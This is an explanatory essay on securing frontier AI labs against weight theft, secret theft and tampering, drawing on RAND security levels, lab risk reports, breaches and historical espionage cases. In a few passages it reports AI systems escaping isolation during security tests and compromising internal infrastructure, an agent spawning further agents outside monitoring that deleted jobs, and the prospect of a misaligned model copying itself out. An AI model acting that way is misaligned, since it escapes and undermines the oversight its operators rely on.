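# Can frontier AI labs be secured against theft and sabotage? The case for and against, and what it means for priorities

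## What has to be protected, from whom, and what would count as success

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Securing a lab means stopping outsiders from stealing or reading its models and research (confidentiality) and stopping anyone from secretly changing them (integrity). Banks and drug companies have the same tasks, but AI labs may have to face different attackers. Their models have military and intelligence uses, so the world's most capable spy services have reason to want them. Many people who work on AI risk also believe that a theft at the wrong moment could contribute to a catastrophe.

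Few people in the debate deny that the labs are targets. The disagreement is about whether known methods can stop the strongest attackers in the time available and at a price that a company facing competition would pay. It is harder to settle than it needs to be because people often have different assets, attackers and ideas of success in mind.

### What a thief would want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The standard work on protecting them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND. It concentrates on weights partly because they embody everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the accumulated improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs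 and needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The stolen copy comes without safety filters or monitoring.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. The file is terabytes in size, so exfiltration (moving data out of a lab's systems without permission) is slow and in principle noticeable. Most employees can use a model without read access to the file.

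Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, are far less bulky than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, includes in this category methods for the main training run, for improving a model afterwards, and for running it cheaply or well. These methods matter because they get more out of the same computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method has no immediate benefit but improves every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The most valuable methods can also be very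 short. Experts at RAND's workshop remarked that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Training data and source code lie between the two. Labs scrape much of their data from the public web or buy it from brokers who also sell to others, so they never had exclusive control of it. Code is more sensitive because it contains algorithmic secrets. A training recipe may be in a code repository, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and a thief can get it from any of them.

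The training process also needs protection, because an attacker who alters the data, the code or the training run can change how the finished model behaves without stealing anything. RAND's 2024 list of attack methods omits such tampering because it is seldom a step towards theft. A lab could meet every benchmark for preventing weight theft and still be vulnerable to tampering.

Motives for theft vary with the asset and the thief. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development, sell it to another state, or publish it out of ideological conviction. A misaligned model might also copy itself out. Banerjee also gives reasons why thieves may gain less than people assume. A state with few chips could not undercut the original developer's commercial service. The weights reveal the architecture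 but little about how the lab trained the model. And if open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) trail the frontier by only a couple of months, stealing a model gives the thief its capabilities only that much sooner. These points are weakest for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's hypothetical case, a country that is behind steals a model that makes research five times faster, uses it internally and leaps ahead. The case for security is therefore stronger for future and unreleased models than for those already on sale.

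### RAND's attackers and security levels

To find out how a thief might reach the weights, RAND's authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, and compiled 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the file. They admitted a vector if they found evidence that it had worked in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

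- running unauthorised code
- stealing or abusing existing credentials
- breaking the access control system
- going around the access control system, for instance by finding a forgotten, less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as planting code in machine-learning software, or distillation (training a model on another's outputs to copy part of its ability)
- reaching data or networks that seem out of reach, such as isolated ones, or reading secrets from a machine's electrical emanations
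- physical access, from a planted device up to military takeover
- compromising suppliers
- human intelligence: bribery, extortion, or placing an agent among the job candidates

Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A lab with flawless software can still lose its weights if an administrator takes a bribe. Some attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

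RAND then sorted attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes. The budgets are upper limits for one operation and exclude infrastructure the attacker already owns.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget up to | Who this includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
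| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; stronger groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with little money but real access | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
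| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

An insider here means someone with legitimate access who misuses it. RAND put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending robustly against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

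RAND makes a much weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of the operations in its class, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations that the strongest states care about most. RAND also said that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, though it has since published a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*. The label "SL5" also doesn't specify which asset is safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a parallel set of five levels for algorithmic secrets, with 44 attack vectors, and note that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its secrets.

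A lab that thwarts most attacks could still lose its weights, because attackers can try many times. RAND's experts rated the chance that a single operation using a given method would succeed, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the total risk. The top states can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year, though not all against AI labs. If a lab has a 95% chance of defeating each operation and the attempts are independent, its chance of defeating ten in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

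The scheme is quite trustworthy at the lower levels, where the experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and on what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others held that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. The published record cannot settle this disagreement, because the best operations stay secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The definitions are a good common vocabulary, but the evidence behind them is thinnest for the most capable attackers, who matter most to the dispute.

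### The security-focused view and its premises

Many computer security professionals want labs to be secure for ordinary commercial reasons. Proponents of the security-focused view go further and argue that theft and sabotage of frontier AI are among the main routes to catastrophe, and that preventing them deserves early priority. Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) made an early case for this view in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but wrote in their own names. They argued that unmitigated attacks would make it more likely that malicious or careless people steal transformative AI and deploy it first. Attacks would also destabilise any race between developers and leave too little time for safety research and testing. They add in a footnote that even a lab with a comfortable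 lead will be readier to spend months on safety checks if its leaders are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

Zabel and Muehlhauser described this as a common view among people who had studied the matter for years, but the field was tiny. Open Philanthropy had been looking for one full-time security expert since February 2018 without success, and Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated total demand for such specialists, across AI and biosecurity, at three to fifteen people.

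Ladish and Heim took up the argument in 2022, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. Ladish was working on security at Anthropic at the time, and later recalled in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the company's security team then had two people, both part-time. The 2022 post also explained why the problem is hard. Modern AI systems rely on a huge amount of other people's software and hardware; the Linux kernel alone has more than 20 million lines of code. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and each developer of such a system has a laptop that an attacker might compromise. Earlier projects with very high stakes, including the Manhattan Project, had failed to keep their secrets. Ladish and Heim concluded that a safe path to advanced AI would need an "extraordinary" security effort. They also observed that the danger depends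 on what governments believe, because a state that thinks AI is strategically decisive will attack the labs whether or not it is right.

The view spread quickly after that. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) made it part of the charity's standard advice on high-impact careers. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most alarmed version of the case in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, writing that the labs could barely hold off amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. The talk *The AI Security Landscape*, by two researchers who co-wrote RAND's report, summed up the view as "you can't be safe if you're not secure".

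As an argument, the view needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if hostile or careless people control it, or if its developers rush.
2. Theft or sabotage would make one of those outcomes notably more likely.
3. Highly capable attackers, states above all, will try.
4. Added effort would appreciably reduce their chance of success in the time available.
5. The work has to start before the need is obvious.

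A reader can accept the danger and the attackers' interest and still reject the conclusion. Banerjee's remarks on what a thief gains cast doubt on the second premise. The fourth premise, that the problem is tractable, attracts the sharpest disagreement and is the least clearly stated. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post called it "an untested hypothesis" and thought it well worth testing, since many plans for safe AI fail if nobody can secure the project that carries them out.

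### Four things "tractable" can mean

Someone who says that frontier AI cannot be secured may have any of four standards in mind.

The most demanding standard of success is to stop every attack forever. No careful author proposes it, and RAND's definition of SL5 requires stopping only "most" attacks. Nothing is unhackable, but that rules out only this standard.

A more economic standard is that stealing a model should cost more than rebuilding it. By a rough comparison using RAND's figures, a standard state operation costs at most $10 million, about an eighth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so theft is much cheaper for a state that can mount one. A top-priority operation, at its $1 billion ceiling, costs five times as much as training Gemini Ultra. These figures suggest that a lab could remove the financial motive by stopping standard operations, since a thief would then need a top-priority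 one, but they overstate the deterrent. States reuse tools and access, so, as RAND points out, the marginal cost of one more attack is far below its full price. And a country that cannot buy enough chips cannot rebuild the model at any price.

A third standard is to delay theft by a year or two. This is less demanding than it may seem, because stolen models lose value fast. Suppose the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Two years after a model is trained for $200 million, anyone who has kept up with the methods could match it with an eighth of the computing power, which would cost $25 million at constant chip prices. Delay would also be enough in the case Zabel and Muehlhauser's footnote describes, where a lab needs to keep its secrets only until it finishes its safety checks.

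The last standard is readiness, the ability to switch on high security when it is needed. A lab might judge that today's models don't justify an SL5 effort and still want the option for a later one. The obstacle is lead time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may one day need the upper levels to begin on buildings and personnel vetting early, because doing so "preserves optionality" while the timing remains uncertain. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, if a security team put a finished SL5 system into force all at once, the system would collapse under requests from staff who could no longer do their work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that US defence and intelligence bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility before anyone depends on them.

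A lab could meet some of the four and fail others. For example, it could permanently fail the first and second, meet the third for its most important model, and be far from meeting the fourth.

### Greenblatt and jbash

An exchange in the comments under a LessWrong post, *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, shows how easily the standards are confused. The post sketched a plan for when AI makes AI research ten times faster. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the plan neglected security. Greenblatt wrote that by then one would want fully "state proof" protection of the weights, at SL5, and soon afterwards the same protection for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use inside the lab, such as a foreign power running its weapons research on the lab's own chips. This did not seem on track to Greenblatt, who expected "a huge scramble".

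A commenter, jbash, who had left a career in formal security work, answered that fully state-proof security "definitely isn't" a thing, which addresses the first standard. Greenblatt dropped the word "fully" and gave a definition that belongs to the third: a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years.

Even the more precise target was disputed. At first jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three chief aims, on a par with the regime's survival. Against that level of effort, jbash ruled out 80% protection over two years unless the thing to be protected was never created. Greenblatt explained that the phrase meant one of the three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year, which is RAND's OC5. jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect two years of protection for a file in daily use, and argued that RAND's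 list omits several standard spying techniques.

A separate objection from jbash is that nobody would adopt the SL5 measures even if they worked, because the isolation and supply-chain requirements alone would rule them out. The objection draws on that earlier career, in which jbash repeatedly told clients that only one measure would give the assurance they asked for, then watched them refuse it, install something inadequate and call it equivalent. Any lab that did adopt the real measures, jbash argues, would more or less shut itself down and leave the lead to a less careful rival. So jbash would rather put effort into limiting the damage after a theft, but doubts that labs would do that either, since they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

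Greenblatt and jbash disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt set a target and said that the labs were not on course to reach it, and jbash predicted that they never would. They disagree about whether a determined effort could change the outcome, and neither gave evidence that would settle it. On the technical question, jbash's view is near one end of the range that RAND found among its own experts. Greenblatt's 80% figure is a stronger claim than the RAND text it relies on. RAND says that SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations, which is compatible with a success rate well below 80%. The institutional objection is more damaging than the technical one, because it would hold even if every SL5 measure worked as designed.

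### What an 85% target implies

Greenblatt's target is specific enough to calculate with. The middle of its range is an 85% chance that a lab keeps its weights from being stolen for two years. If the risk is the same in both years, the chance of getting through one year is the square root of 0.85, or about 92.2%, so the yearly risk of theft is about 7.8%. At 80% the yearly risk would be 10.6%, and at 90% it would be 5.1%. If the 7.8% yearly risk continued for five years, there would be a 67% chance that the weights were still safe.

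That is for one lab. A thief who wants a frontier model does not care whose it is, and several labs hold comparable ones. With four such labs, each at 85% and each facing its own top-priority operation, and with independent risks, the chance that none of them is robbed in two years is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52.

So if every lab met a target that jbash considers out of reach, the chance that none of their weights were stolen would still be only about 52%. Raising that to 85% would require each lab to have about a 96% chance of keeping its weights safe over two years, or a yearly risk of 2%. If a second, equally capable state also tried separately, the 52% would fall to 27%.

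Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. By definition, a state has only a handful of top-priority operations, and it may not direct four of them at AI labs, especially after the first succeeds. But a thief who picks only one lab will pick the weakest, which can't be identified from an average. If three labs each have a 95% chance of avoiding theft and the fourth has a 50% chance, the chance that no lab loses a model is 43%, lower than if all four had an 85% chance.

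Of these assumptions, independence is the most clearly false. Labs buy chips from the same few designers, rent from the same cloud companies and build on the same open-source software. Ladish and Heim named suppliers as targets because states commonly attack a vendor to reach a well-defended customer. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through shared software as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. If there is a 5% chance over two years that one compromised supplier exposes the weights of all four labs at once, and the rest of each lab's 15% risk is independent, the chance that no lab is robbed rises from 52% to 61%, because thefts are more likely to happen together. But the chance that all four lose their weights rises from one in two thousand to one in twenty. Shared suppliers therefore slightly reduce the risk that at least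 one copy is stolen, but multiply the risk by a hundred for anyone counting on at least one careful lab to keep a model that no rival has. No lab can remove that shared risk by improving only its own defences.

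## How secure the leading labs are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates but not states (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

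Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the labs say about risk and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

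Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. An outside assessor misses undisclosed controls, but also misses forgotten copies of the weights, misconfigured servers and administrators who ignore the rules, so the rating could be wrong in either direction. The lack of access also matters less because Anthropic's own documents point to much the same rating.

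### What Anthropic does not claim to stop

Anthropic protects its strongest models under a standard it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The aim is for the weights to be highly protected against most attackers. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic excluded these attackers from that aim:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for instance through new attack techniques or by compromising an insider
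- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on zero-days (software flaws that the defenders don't yet know about)
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights

The last exclusion is broad, because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition requires no special skill or foreign backing. Yet SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. So Anthropic does not claim to meet SL3 in full, and Rosen's "not even fully" is close to the company's own position. Several of Anthropic's controls would still hinder a dishonest employee, even though sophisticated insiders are out of scope.

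The February report lists ten controls that protect against different steps of a theft. A thief who gets an employee's password through a fake login page still can't log in, because that also takes a hardware key tied to the real site. Malware does not run on the employee's computer, because only pre-approved software can. If the thief steals a login token, privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems holding the weights. Barriers within the network make it harder to reach more sensitive machines from less sensitive ones. A second employee has to approve access to the weights. Cloud settings block copies to storage outside the company's perimeter, limits on outgoing traffic slow the transfer, and central monitoring looks for unusual activity in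 the meantime.

This is a serious programme that would frustrate most criminals, but it isn't enough to stop states. A state with zero-days can attack the software that enforces the rules. An engineer it has recruited already has the managed laptop, the approved location and a plausible reason for a colleague to approve the request.

Labs' controls are also more uneven than a single rating shows. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that puts frontier labs at roughly SL3, notes that Anthropic's list of approved software is an SL4 measure. It also counts Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic as progress towards SL4, although Anthropic enforces them on the network and SL4 requires them in hardware. But having a few SL4 measures doesn't put a lab partway to SL4, because a thief can take the least protected route.

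Anthropic wrote in its next risk report, published in August 2026, that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet defend against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, highlights this admission. Anthropic also redacted its caveats to six of its ten controls and did not identify which six. Withholding these details is a defensible way to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, the two-person rule has significant exceptions.

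Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose own security varies, which creates more places to attack. Its models are improving faster than its defences. And when Anthropic restricts legitimate access to its models' abilities, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

According to the August report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have identical weights. Because Mythos 5 is skilled at hacking, Anthropic offers it by invitation only, but sells Fable 5 to the public with broader filters that block dangerous requests. The filters are not part of the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have the restricted model.

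### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic looks bad in this account partly because it publishes more. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, requires extra security during development for models that have reached "Critical" capability or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI for accepting that unreleased models may need more protection than public ones, but finds the details of these measures vague or missing. The trigger also leaves gaps, because labs keep versions without safeguards for testing and others that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of these may never go through an evaluation that could classify them as Critical, and some may be more dangerous than the public model without reaching that threshold.

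OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's own models escaped their isolation during security tests with reduced safeguards and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. It also asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. This is close to the demand made by Neuberger, who was criticising OpenAI among other companies.

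The ratings in the Financial Times account cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. For other companies, the evidence is mostly written commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found provisions on securing model weights in 11 companies' policies. These policies show what companies intend to do, and the details mattered a great deal in Anthropic's case. The lack of published ratings for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is not evidence that they are more or less secure. If Anthropic's remark about the whole industry is right, none of them can stop a determined state either, but Anthropic cannot see inside its competitors' systems.

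### Whether security is improving

In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported on research by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies and had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The newspaper described some leading labs' defences against espionage as "pitiful". Two years later *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the labs at roughly SL3, and in December 2026 the reported reviews rated two of them at or just below that level. These assessments do not necessarily show that security improved and then levelled off.

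The estimates can't show whether lab security has improved or declined. Gladstone relied on conversations with staff, the essay describes the industry in general terms, and RAND judged two companies from outside. Even if all three had used the same five-level scale, the errors would be too large to reveal a trend. Suppose two assessors are each typically wrong by half a level, independently. The difference between their ratings would then typically be off by about 0.7 of a level (the square root of 0.5² + 0.5²), so a lab could improve by half a level between the two assessments and still appear to have slipped.

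Comparing one company's reports with each other avoids most of this problem. Anthropic's February and August reports list the same ten controls and leave out the same kinds of attacker. The strongest model in the February report was Claude Opus 4.6. The August report covers Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept from general release because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. The published scope of protection therefore did not change over those six months, while the models became more valuable. The controls may have become stricter under the same names, but the redactions make that impossible to check.

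The labs are putting more effort into security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, where even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Anthropic's security team once consisted of two part-time people, so this is a large change. But it is mainly a change in what the labs put into security, and many of the measures target spies in the office, so a rating of network defences might hardly reflect them.

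### Known breaches and espionage

Several incidents show how outsiders have actually got in, and what they got.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. The public found out only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. Staff messages are a likely place to find algorithmic secrets, and the controls that guard the model weights would not have protected those messages.

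*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a series of security failures at Anthropic in spring 2026. In March, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Neither leak required an attacker. In April, there were reports that an unauthorised group had used access given to a contractor to reach Mythos Preview itself, on the day Anthropic announced a limited release to selected partners.

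Anthropic's August report describes what appears to be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, which rate and correct model outputs, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

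The contractors used the model without authorisation until Anthropic cut off their access. They took no weights or customer data and did not enter Anthropic's core network. If they had stolen the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the model. Still, people with modest resources reached one of the most closely held models in the world through a supplier, the kind of route a state would look for.

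A larger failure on the same platforms lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, when traffic from all of Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the biological filters. It covered about 133 million exchanges and roughly 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. In judging Anthropic's security, it is more troubling that the company failed to notice for eleven months that a control was off.

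CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Claude. The break-in suggests that the outer defences of a lab rated near SL3 can be breached by a team much smaller than the crime syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop, though it doesn't prove that the researchers could have reached the weights.

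By November the reported threats had become physical. The cases in the Financial Times investigation included a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, the defence software company. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they join. These reports support the premise that capable attackers will try, but they don't show how often attackers succeed, and an applicant with a false identity may be seeking a salary rather than trying to steal a model.

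### Why nobody has confirmed a theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment backed by many governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and that still appears to be true a year later. The 2026 breaches involved access to models, source code and internal systems. The December story described vulnerability to theft but did not claim that a theft had occurred. If the labs are as exposed as they admit, the lack of any known theft needs an explanation.

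Good defence probably helps explain why outsiders in the known breaches got other things but not the weights, since labs near SL3 should stop most criminals. But it can't explain why no state has stolen the weights, if any have tried, because Anthropic says it can't promise to stop states.

Perhaps states have not tried very hard to steal from the labs. Until recently a foreign government could get much of what it wanted by using the models through ordinary accounts, distilling them, or waiting for open-weight models to catch up, without using up valuable zero-days. If this is the main explanation, it is little comfort about the future, because Anthropic itself expects theft to become more attractive as the easier routes close. There is also more worth stealing. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant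 threat" to cryptographic systems. A spy service would want those discoveries whether or not it had any use for the weights. A written description of a cryptographic weakness is also far smaller than a model, so a good rating for weight security would be little evidence that the description was safe.

The remaining possibility is that someone has stolen weights without the public, or even the lab, knowing. The August report describes an AI agent that an employee had set to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. It started further agents that ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Copying weights would leave no such damage to notice, because the originals would stay in place. A lab might also know about a theft and not disclose it. OpenAI said nothing publicly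 for more than a year after its messaging system was breached.

The lack of public reports of stolen frontier weights is stronger evidence against theft by some groups than by others. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals have ever stolen frontier weights. Criminals would probably sell the model, publish it or demand a ransom, so assume that 80% of such thefts would become public. The chance of a hidden theft is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance of no theft is 0.7. Since no theft has been reported, the reader should lower the estimate to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%.

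We can start from the same 30% estimate for theft by a state. A state would have good reason to run the model secretly, and RAND's experts reported that such attacks seldom become public. If only 10% of such thefts came to light, the lack of public reports would lower the estimate from 30% to 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28%. The 30% is only an illustration, but for any starting figure, the lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that criminals have not taken the weights and almost no evidence about states.

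## What the record of other high-value targets shows

The labs' own history can't settle whether a determined state could steal the weights, so both sides argue from older cases. Pessimists cite military and government secrets that foreign states took despite heavy protection, while optimists cite things that nobody seems to have stolen, chiefly nuclear weapons and the master keys of internet encryption. These cases differ greatly in how hard the defender tried and what the attacker had to do.

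### The spies inside Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and its laboratory at Los Alamos had tight wartime security. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, an alarmed fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. Everyone needed a clearance and a pass, and from December 1943 censors read personal mail. Inside the fence the rules were looser. The director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave written material to anyone whose work it would help, and did not restrict conversation. A weekly colloquium kept the scientists informed about each other's work, although the general in charge complained that they discussed too much.

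The Manhattan Project kept its secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. According to the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed information about the bomb to Soviet intelligence from Los Alamos, and none of them knew about the other two. The failure was in vetting. All three had legitimate access, and most of the atomic spies volunteered out of conviction, so there was often no bribe to detect. After the war, British security reviewed Fuchs's record, including old allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he was exposed in 1949 because poor Soviet code security let American codebreakers read reports of his meetings.

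The Department of Energy estimates that the spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet test came about 49 months after the first American one. On that estimate, the gap would have been about 61 to 67 months without the spies, so the United States lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of its lead to espionage. It kept the rest because the Soviet Union still had to build the factories and produce the plutonium. A stolen bomb design is therefore more like a stolen algorithmic secret than like stolen weights, which any thief with enough chips can use as they are.

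Secrecy also had an early success. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his finding that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that this doomed the German effort. His argument relies heavily on one measurement, but it is plausible that a few people made a difference by keeping one simple finding secret for a while.

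### Weak suppliers and a stolen password

The design of the F-35, an American fighter aircraft, was spread across many companies. Ladish puts the cost of its intellectual property at more than $50 billion in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Chinese hackers broke into the less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. Chinese military officers took part in a years-long campaign against the major defense contractors, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. *Chinese Man Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Military Aircraft Data* (2016) reported that the deputy defense secretary had acknowledged that stolen contractor data helped China develop weapons systems.

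The amount of data stolen matters here because optimists count on the size of model weights to make them hard to steal. The Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35* reports that a leaked American intelligence document put the data China took from US defence and government networks, including F-35 data, at more than 50 terabytes. If the thieves had moved it evenly over five years, that would be about 27 gigabytes a day, which could easily go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic of large organisations. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take about ten weeks to steal. The size of the weights therefore makes them hard to steal only if the lab limits and monitors outgoing data.

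The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the background files of people with security clearances, including details of debts and relationships that could be used for blackmail. In May 2014, while officials were dealing with one intruder, a second entered with a contractor's stolen credentials. SecurityWeek reports that the second intruder went unnoticed for nearly a year and took background files in the summer, personnel records in December and fingerprints early in 2015. The Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of 'Cyber Hygiene' Led to OPM Hack* reports that the theft affected 21.5 million people's background information. The CIA kept its staff in a different database, but Ladish explains that supposed diplomats who were missing from the OPM files stood out as likely CIA officers.

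The missing control, two-factor login, was cheap, and federal agencies were already supposed to use it. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that it would have shut the intruder out (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2016). The committee's Democrats called the findings incomplete, and how the attackers first got in remains unclear. Still, OPM is poor evidence that strong security is impossible, because OPM didn't have it. The case fits jbash's institutional objection much better, since an agency with strong reasons to act left a known gap open for years.

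### Natanz and the isolated network

Iran took the security of its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz seriously, and the plant's control systems had no internet connection. The United States and Israel still managed to infect them with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the plant's centrifuges. According to press accounts collected in RAND's appendix of breaches, the attackers first attacked five vendors and set up several front companies to get a mechanic into the plant with a USB device. The worm used at least four zero-days. The operation reportedly cost around a billion dollars, the upper budget limit for RAND's top class of attacker.

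Isolation failed because people and equipment still had to go in and out, which is a common weakness. RAND cites a count of 17 malware families that crossed air gaps by USB over 15 years. One of its experts said that operators of secret government networks who test for leaks find about 300 unintended connections a year.

Natanz is more relevant to tampering than to theft of weights, though, because the saboteurs had to get a small program in but never had to bring a large file out. Researchers have sent data from isolated computers by ultrasound and stray radio signals, but many of RAND's experts thought these channels were too slow for a full set of weights. The channels could carry a decryption key, but that would help only a thief who could also get the encrypted file.

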